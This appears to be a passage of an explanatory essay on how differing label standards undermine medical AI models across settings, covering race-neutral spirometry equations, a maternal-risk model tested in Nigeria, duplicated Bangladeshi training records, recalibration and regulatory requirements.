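In *IndicSafe*, the safety test in South Asian languages, a GPT-4o grader agreed with human annotators less about political and ambiguous requests than about plainly harmful ones. GPT-4o is an old model now, and a newer one might agree with people more often. But some of the gap may arise because the annotators disagree with each other, and even a better grader can't match conflicting opinions at once.

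### What more data can't settle

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million patients, 80% from setting A and 20% from setting B, with correct labels for each. The only input is the blood reading. Of the patients with a reading of 6.5, 80% are labeled "low-risk" and 20% "high-risk", so the model's best estimate of the chance of high risk is 20%. Training on a billion patients would bring its estimate closer to 20%, but 20% is wrong in both settings. As before, the model would need to know which setting a patient is in to get both right.

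Koyun's study includes a rough test of what happens when the meaning of the label changes. In four further pairs of data sets, the classifier was trained on one task, such as telling two kinds of bowel polyp apart, and tested on another, such as finding tumours in lymph nodes. The average AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. This result is unsurprising, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the tissue and the hospitals changed too.

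Training the classifier on more labels from its original task made its probabilities less well calibrated on the new task in 28 of 32 combinations of model and pair. Between the Camelyon hospitals, where "tumour" always meant the same thing, this happened in only 10 of 160. Koyun attributes the difference to how badly the classifier transfers, whatever the reason, since eight of those ten cases involved CLIP, the weakest model. Either way, a developer who responds to bad results in a new setting by collecting more labels from the old one may end up with a model that is just as inaccurate but more confident.

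Large models may often be able to infer context. For example, a model that can recognise a hospital from its dye could in principle learn that hospital's grading habits, but it would need labels from that hospital to do so. It has no such labels for a new hospital, and it can't learn the grading habits from the dye alone.

Language models can do better because people can describe the context to them in words. If a clinic in B includes its guideline in the instructions, a capable model may well apply the 6.0 threshold even if nearly everything it has read uses 7.0. The classifier in the original clinic example couldn't use such instructions. Naming the place may not be enough, though. When Lee and colleagues added "in Singapore" to their question about hateful posts, GPT-4 agreed with Singapore's annotators slightly less often than before. A clinic can supply a threshold for a blood test,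 but there may be no written guideline on which jokes Singaporeans find hateful.

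## Should there be one standard or a local one for each population?

Giving a model the clinic's own threshold assumes that the clinic should have a separate one. In lung medicine, doctors long held that different races needed different norms. The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body in the field, changed its position on this in 2023.

### Two ways to define normal lungs

A patient breathes out as hard as possible into a spirometer, which records the total volume (forced vital capacity, or FVC) and the volume in the first second (FEV1). Tall people have bigger lungs and lung function declines with age, so no single volume is normal for everyone. Laboratories use a reference equation instead, roughly like this:

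1. Collect measurements from people with no history of smoking or breathing problems.
2. Fit an equation that predicts volume from age, sex, height and, in the older versions, race.
3. Express a patient's volume as a z score, the number of standard deviations above or below the prediction.
4. Call the volume abnormal if z is below −1.645, where the lowest 5% of the healthy group fall.

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI) published race-specific equations in 2012, based on 74,187 people from 33 countries. Black people in these data had smaller lung volumes than White people of the same age, sex and height, so the equations predict smaller volumes for them. In *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea*, Non, Bailey and colleagues (2023) fitted a similar equation to data from 3,700 healthy Americans. Its term for Black participants multiplies the expected FEV1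 by e^(−0.170), or about 0.84.

GLI later refitted its equations without race, using data from the same people and giving more weight to groups with few members. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended this version, GLI Global, for every patient. Boas, Tan and Ren (2025) point out in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* that it is a weighted average of the race-specific equations. "Race-neutral" means that doctors don't need to know a patient's race to use it.

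### The same lungs with different labels

In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) applied both sets of equations to 8,431 people tested at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2020. The biggest change was in restriction, a pattern in which the lungs hold too little air.

| | Black patients | White patients |
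|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 2,722 | 5,709 |
| Restriction by the race-specific equations | 730 (26.8%) | 1,288 (22.6%) |
| Restriction by the race-neutral equations | 1,021 (37.5%) | 1,029 (18.0%) |
| Labels that changed | 291 gained | 259 lost |

The diagnosis requires low values for both FVC and total lung capacity. Only the limit for FVC had changed, not anyone's lungs. Both systems used a limit for total lung capacity derived only from White people, so the old labels were never consistently race-specific.

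Moffett and colleagues calculate that the switch would add almost a million cases of restriction among Black Americans if everyone with respiratory symptoms resembled these patients. That estimate is probably too high, because people whose doctors send them for full lung testing tend to be sicker than others with symptoms.

Suppose a model had learned this hospital's old labels perfectly. By the new labels, it would find only 730 of the 1,021 Black patients with restriction, or 71%. It would find all the White patients with restriction, but 20% of the White patients it flagged would be false alarms. It would still be right about 93.5% of all patients, and it would score 100% if tested on more patients labeled the old way.

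Removing race from the model's inputs wouldn't fix this, because the labels also depend on race. Two people of different races with the same age, sex, height and lung volumes could have different old labels, so a model without race as an input would learn a compromise between the two limits. If its inputs also included chest X-rays, it might infer race from them.

As with the blood readings in the clinic example, a developer can compute and compare both sets of labels only if the data set contains the volumes in litres.

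### Arguments for each equation

The best argument for race-specific equations is that they fit data from healthy people better. When Non and colleagues added race to their equation, its measure of explained variability rose from 0.485 to 0.547. If the difference between healthy groups is harmless, a shared norm will label too many people in one group as ill and too few in the other.

The switch lowered Black patients' FVC z-scores by 0.46 on average and raised White patients' by 0.42. If healthy people's scores shift by the same amounts and follow a bell curve, about 12% of healthy Black people and 2% of healthy White people would fall below the limit for FVC, instead of 5% of each.

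The argument for a shared norm is that doctors want to find disease, and race-specific equations don't seem to help them find it. When Non and colleagues applied several equations to current and former smokers, the race-specific ones were no better at explaining who was short of breath or whose chest scans showed damage. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality whatever the patient's race.

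These findings are compatible because race can help predict how much air a healthy person breathes out without helping to predict who is ill. Race may partly stand in for things like polluted air. Boas and colleagues think that genetic ancestry also contributes, but that race is a poor substitute for it. The racial differences remained when Non and colleagues replaced height with other body measurements, so body shape does not seem to explain them.

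Vyas and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the records of 24,662 patients at a Boston hospital. If the new labels are right, Black patients who were relabeled from "normal" to "abnormal" should lose lung function faster than those who stayed "normal". The table gives the average yearly change in FEV1.

| | Normal by both equations | Label changed | Abnormal by both equations |
|---|---|---|---|
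| Black patients | −1.59% | −2.06% | −1.89% |
| White patients | −1.97% | −1.82% | −2.45% |

The study is weak evidence for the new labels. The pattern favours the new equation, and the paper's summary describes the relabelled Black patients' decline as "accelerated", but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 110 Black patients had a changed label for FEV1. For FVC, the relabelled Black patients declined no faster than those whose label stayed normal. White patients with abnormal FVC by both equations had the slowest decline, perhaps because the sickest had died or stopped coming.

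Boas and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion from two other studies, one of 24,630 children and one of 24,279 people with cystic fibrosis. They write that doctors have likely underestimated lung disease in Black and other minority patients. They may be right, but those studies only compared the results of the two equations, and that comparison can't show which equation is better.

A label of "abnormal" also has mixed effects on the person who gets it. It can speed up treatment, a transplant referral or a disability payment, but it can also rule them out of a job that requires healthy lungs.

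Most specialists seem to have accepted the change. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 of them, nearly all at academic hospitals, for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*. Of these, 64% supported race-neutral equations, while 9% wanted only race-specific ones. When asked for the main disadvantage of race-neutral equations, a quarter mentioned misclassified disease. Only 29% of those invited replied, so the true level of support could be quite different.

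### When a local norm hides harm

A limit set at the fifth percentile of a local reference group flags 5% of that group, however healthy or sick its members are. If everyone in a town grew up breathing smoke, an equation fitted to the town's non-smokers will classify their smaller lungs as normal. Similarly, a bone-age atlas made from Malawian children would have hidden the delay that the Ohio atlas revealed in them. But a shared standard can make a healthy child look ill because her population matures at a different pace.

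Which norm is better depends on what someone wants to know. A doctor who suspects a growth disorder needs the local average, while a health ministry checking whether children are growing as well as they could needs a standard based on well-fed children.

Treatment limits should depend mainly on where harm begins. If the same lung volume carries the same risk for everyone, as the mortality research suggests, there should be one limit. In the clinic example, harm begins at 7.0 in setting A and 6.0 in setting B, so each setting should have its own. We can't tell which situation we are in from the measurements alone, because healthy averages can differ between groups in both.

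Another option is to replace group membership with the factors that make the group different. Brems and colleagues asked the specialists about a possible new equation that would include other factors, such as seated height, and the specialists liked it about as much as the current race-neutral one. Adding English proficiency to the Puerto Rican income data applies the same idea. This approach works only if someone can identify and measure the right factors.

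### A maternal-risk model in Nigeria

Even when people agree on a standard, a model may not meet it somewhere new. In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*, researchers used mainly Asian data to build a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies, and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*.

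The inputs were age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, temperature and three quantities derived from the circulation measurements. The model combined three standard learning methods and used a logistic regression to weight their outputs.

| Measure | Internal test | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |

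AUROC, another name for the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who isn't high-risk. To get the calibration error, researchers group the predictions by size, compare each group's average prediction with the share of women in it who were high-risk, and average the gaps. In Nigeria, the predicted probabilities were off by about 23 percentage points on average. In the last row, the threshold allows false alarms for 20% of the women who aren't high-risk, and the model misses about a quarter of those who are.

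The model did worst among the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where its AUROC was 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.430 to 0.732), so it may have been no better than guessing. Its false-positive rate there was 66.7%. Yesil describes this as misclassifying two-thirds of diabetic pregnant women, but the rate covers only women in that third who weren't high-risk, and a woman can be in the top third without having diabetes.

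"Fail" is also a strong word for an AUROC of 0.865. The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on a data set available from the public collections Kaggle and UCI reached 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on a data set from Mendeley, another collection, reached only 0.816.

Yesil doesn't report who labelled the Nigerian records or by what rule, so some of the drop could come from labellers defining "high-risk" differently. Different labelling standards could also explain some of the drop when the radiology department tested its five tools against its own experts.

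### Where the Bangladeshi labels came from

The Kaggle and UCI data are presumably the widely used maternal-risk records from rural Bangladesh. The official page, Ahmed (2020), *Maternal Health Risk*, lists 1,013 records (papers usually count 1,014), each with six readings and a risk level. Hospitals, community clinics and maternal health centres supplied them through connected sensors.

The page defines the risk level as "predicted", taking the other readings into account. In *Review and Analysis of Risk Factor of Maternal Health in Remote Area*, the paper that introduced the data, Ahmed, Kashem and colleagues thank one doctor for helping to sort the risk factors by intensity. So the label seems to record a judgement about the six readings, not what later happened to the woman or her baby.

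If so, a model trained on these data learns to reproduce a rule whose inputs it is already given, like the model that learned A's threshold of 7.0, and high scores are unsurprising. *IoT Based Risk Level Prediction Model for Maternal Health Care*, a related 2020 paper by Ahmed, reports 97% accuracy for a modified decision tree. A decision tree is a series of cut-offs, so it is well suited to recovering a rule made of cut-offs.

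This also affects what researchers can learn from the model's inputs. *Maternal health risk prediction in Bangladesh using machine learning* (2026) ranks blood sugar as the most important predictor. That could mean blood sugar endangers mothers, or just that whoever set the rule gave it a lot of weight. A model that had learned to treat high sugar as high risk would flag most women with high readings and have trouble distinguishing levels of risk among them. This might be why the Nigerian results were worst in the high-glucose group, though other explanations are possible.

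The records also have some odd features. *Improving prediction of maternal health risks using PCA features and TreeNet model* gives the women's ages as 10 to 70. It reports 406 low-risk, 336 mid-risk and 272 high-risk records, so more than a quarter are in the highest class. A clinic where serious risk is rarer would need to adjust the probabilities even if it accepted the rule.

### Repeated readings in the test set

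The 2026 Bangladeshi study also found 562 repeated readings among the 1,014 records. Its 811 training and 203 test records add up to the full 1,014, so the repeats apparently stayed in the data. The model with the best overall results had an accuracy of 88.2% and an AUC of 0.966.

Repeats can inflate a score because a model may meet a test record that it has already seen in training, with the answer attached. At least 562 records have an identical twin. With a random split of this size, the twin of any test record has an 80% chance of being in the training set. On average, at least

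203 × (562 / 1,014) × 0.80 ≈ 90

of the 203 test records would have a copy there. Suppose a model remembers the answers to those 90 and gets 75% of the other 113 right. Its test accuracy will be (90 + 85) / 203, or 86%, although it is right about only 75% of new women.

Some of the repeats may be different women with the same rounded readings, and memorizing one would then legitimately help a model with another, but that seems unlikely to explain more than half the data set. The usual remedy is to put all of a woman's readings in either the training set or the test set. The data have no patient identifiers, so the practical choice is to remove exact copies before splitting.

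Other researchers have treated every row as a separate person. In *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting Maternal Health Risks in Lower-Middle-Income Countries*, Malde, Girishan Prabhu and colleagues (2025) describe the data as coming from 1,014 pregnant women and report 87.2% accuracy. The systematic review *Transforming perinatal health with AI-predictive models in precision and digital innovations* repeats another study's figure of 1,014 patients.

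In the Nigerian test, the researchers removed 1,987 duplicates from their combined sources, so duplicates may not explain the internal AUROC of 0.964, but it could still be high because the labels follow from the inputs.

### What recalibration can repair

When a model's probabilities are wrong in a new place, a developer can often correct them with a small set of local labels. A common method replaces each probability p with p′, where

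log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

She chooses *a* and *b* to fit the local labels. Changing *a* moves all the probabilities up or down, and changing *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. With *a* = −1.02 and *b* = 1, for example, a predicted risk of 60% becomes 35%, and 30% becomes 13%.

If b is positive, this never changes the order of the patients, so it could remove much of the calibration error of 0.234 but would leave the AUROC at 0.865. The model would still miss a quarter of the high-risk women at 80% specificity, because sensitivity at a fixed specificity depends only on the order. According to Yesil, recalibration and simpler models such as logistic regression held up better across countries than complex combinations.

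In the clinic example, recalibration works if A's model gives a risk that rises smoothly with the blood reading, because B's developer can then adjust its output so that the risk passes 50% at 6.0 instead of 7.0. But if the model outputs just "high-risk" or "low-risk", she can only attach a probability to each label. Of the 900 people in B whom the model labels low-risk, 150 are high-risk, so she would give all 900 a risk of 16.7%. That figure is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for someone with a reading of 6.5 and someone with a reading of 5.0.

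A single correction for everybody can also serve a subgroup badly. Among the Nigerian women with high glucose, a higher threshold would remove a share of the false alarms, but because the AUROC is 0.581, it would also miss nearly as large a share of the women who really are high-risk. This subgroup needs a model with better information. If the local labels follow an unsuitable rule, recalibrating on them will fit the model to that rule.

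### The cost of local labels

If a doctor needs ten minutes to review and label a record, a test on 382 records would take about 64 hours. Suppose a district has 5,000 pregnancies a year, 500 of them high-risk, and uses the model at 80% specificity. Based on the sensitivity in the internal test, the district would expect to miss about 22 high-risk women a year. At the Nigerian sensitivity, it would miss about 128.

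The test wouldn't find the other 106 women by itself, but it would show that the district should not rely on the model alone, or should try one trained on different data. If the district had no screening before, a model that finds 372 of 500 high-risk women might still be worth using, provided the clinics can handle 900 false alarms. Testing still looks well worth 64 hours of a doctor's time.

A label that a doctor assigns in ten minutes may be the wrong kind of label, though, because it records an opinion about the same six readings the model uses. Learning which women came to harm requires following them until after the birth, which takes months and is hardest where few women give birth in a clinic.

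Routine records can make local data easier to collect. The Ifakara Health Institute reports that researchers in Tanzania used 337,027 antenatal records from 187,438 women in 23 regions to predict high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy. They combined the records of each woman's visits, then tested the best model on more than 120,000 further records. A national system can collect records on this scale for all clinics, which few clinics could do alone.

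Data collected locally can still be labeled by a standard from elsewhere. *Dataset for Maternal Health Risks Stratification (MHRS) in Tanzania* (2025) lists the Bangladeshi data among its references. If the Tanzanian dataset also uses the earlier rule for assigning risk levels, it would have the same problem as the Iranian bone-age data, whose labels came from the Ohio atlas.

### Does every site need its own test?

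The case for testing at every site is that a hospital's patients, equipment and labelling rules can all differ from its neighbour's, and a result from one hospital doesn't reveal these differences. Lung-function laboratories, for example, don't all use the same equation. A year after the American Thoracic Society's recommendation, 54% of the specialists who answered Brems and colleagues' question said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation, 30% said race-specific, and 16% weren't sure. Brems and colleagues also report that about 30% of laboratories in the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, had switched to a race-neutral equation before the department paused the change.

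Two American hospitals with identical patients could therefore label the same breath differently. A model that passed at one could do badly at the other, and a national average would hide the difference. Models also need retesting over time, because one that matched a hospital's labels in 2022 might not match them after the laboratory changed its equation.

The main objection to local testing is that small clinics can't do it well. If a test includes 50 high-risk women and the model finds about 75% of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way. If dozens of clinics ran tests this small, some would by chance reject a good model and others would accept a poor one. Clinics that share equipment and labelling rules could pool their records, and each could then check that its own patients and practices resemble the pool. That seems a sensible compromise, provided the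 checks are done.

### What regulators ask for

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The data must take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, and describe in their technical documentation how they labelled the data.

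In the clinic example, the developer would have to write down that she equated "high-risk" with a reading above 7.0, and she would need data suited to setting B if she intended the model for use there. That would give a reviewer a chance to notice the problem. But Article 10 doesn't require a separate test at every hospital.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028.

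The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices in 2021. The regulators ask developers to use the best available methods to establish a reference standard, to understand its limitations, and to test on data that represent the intended patients. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, issued its own version in January 2025. These principles aren't binding, and they don't specify whose norm should count as the reference. Until April 2023, a developer who labelled lung tests with the race-specific equations was following the recommended standard.
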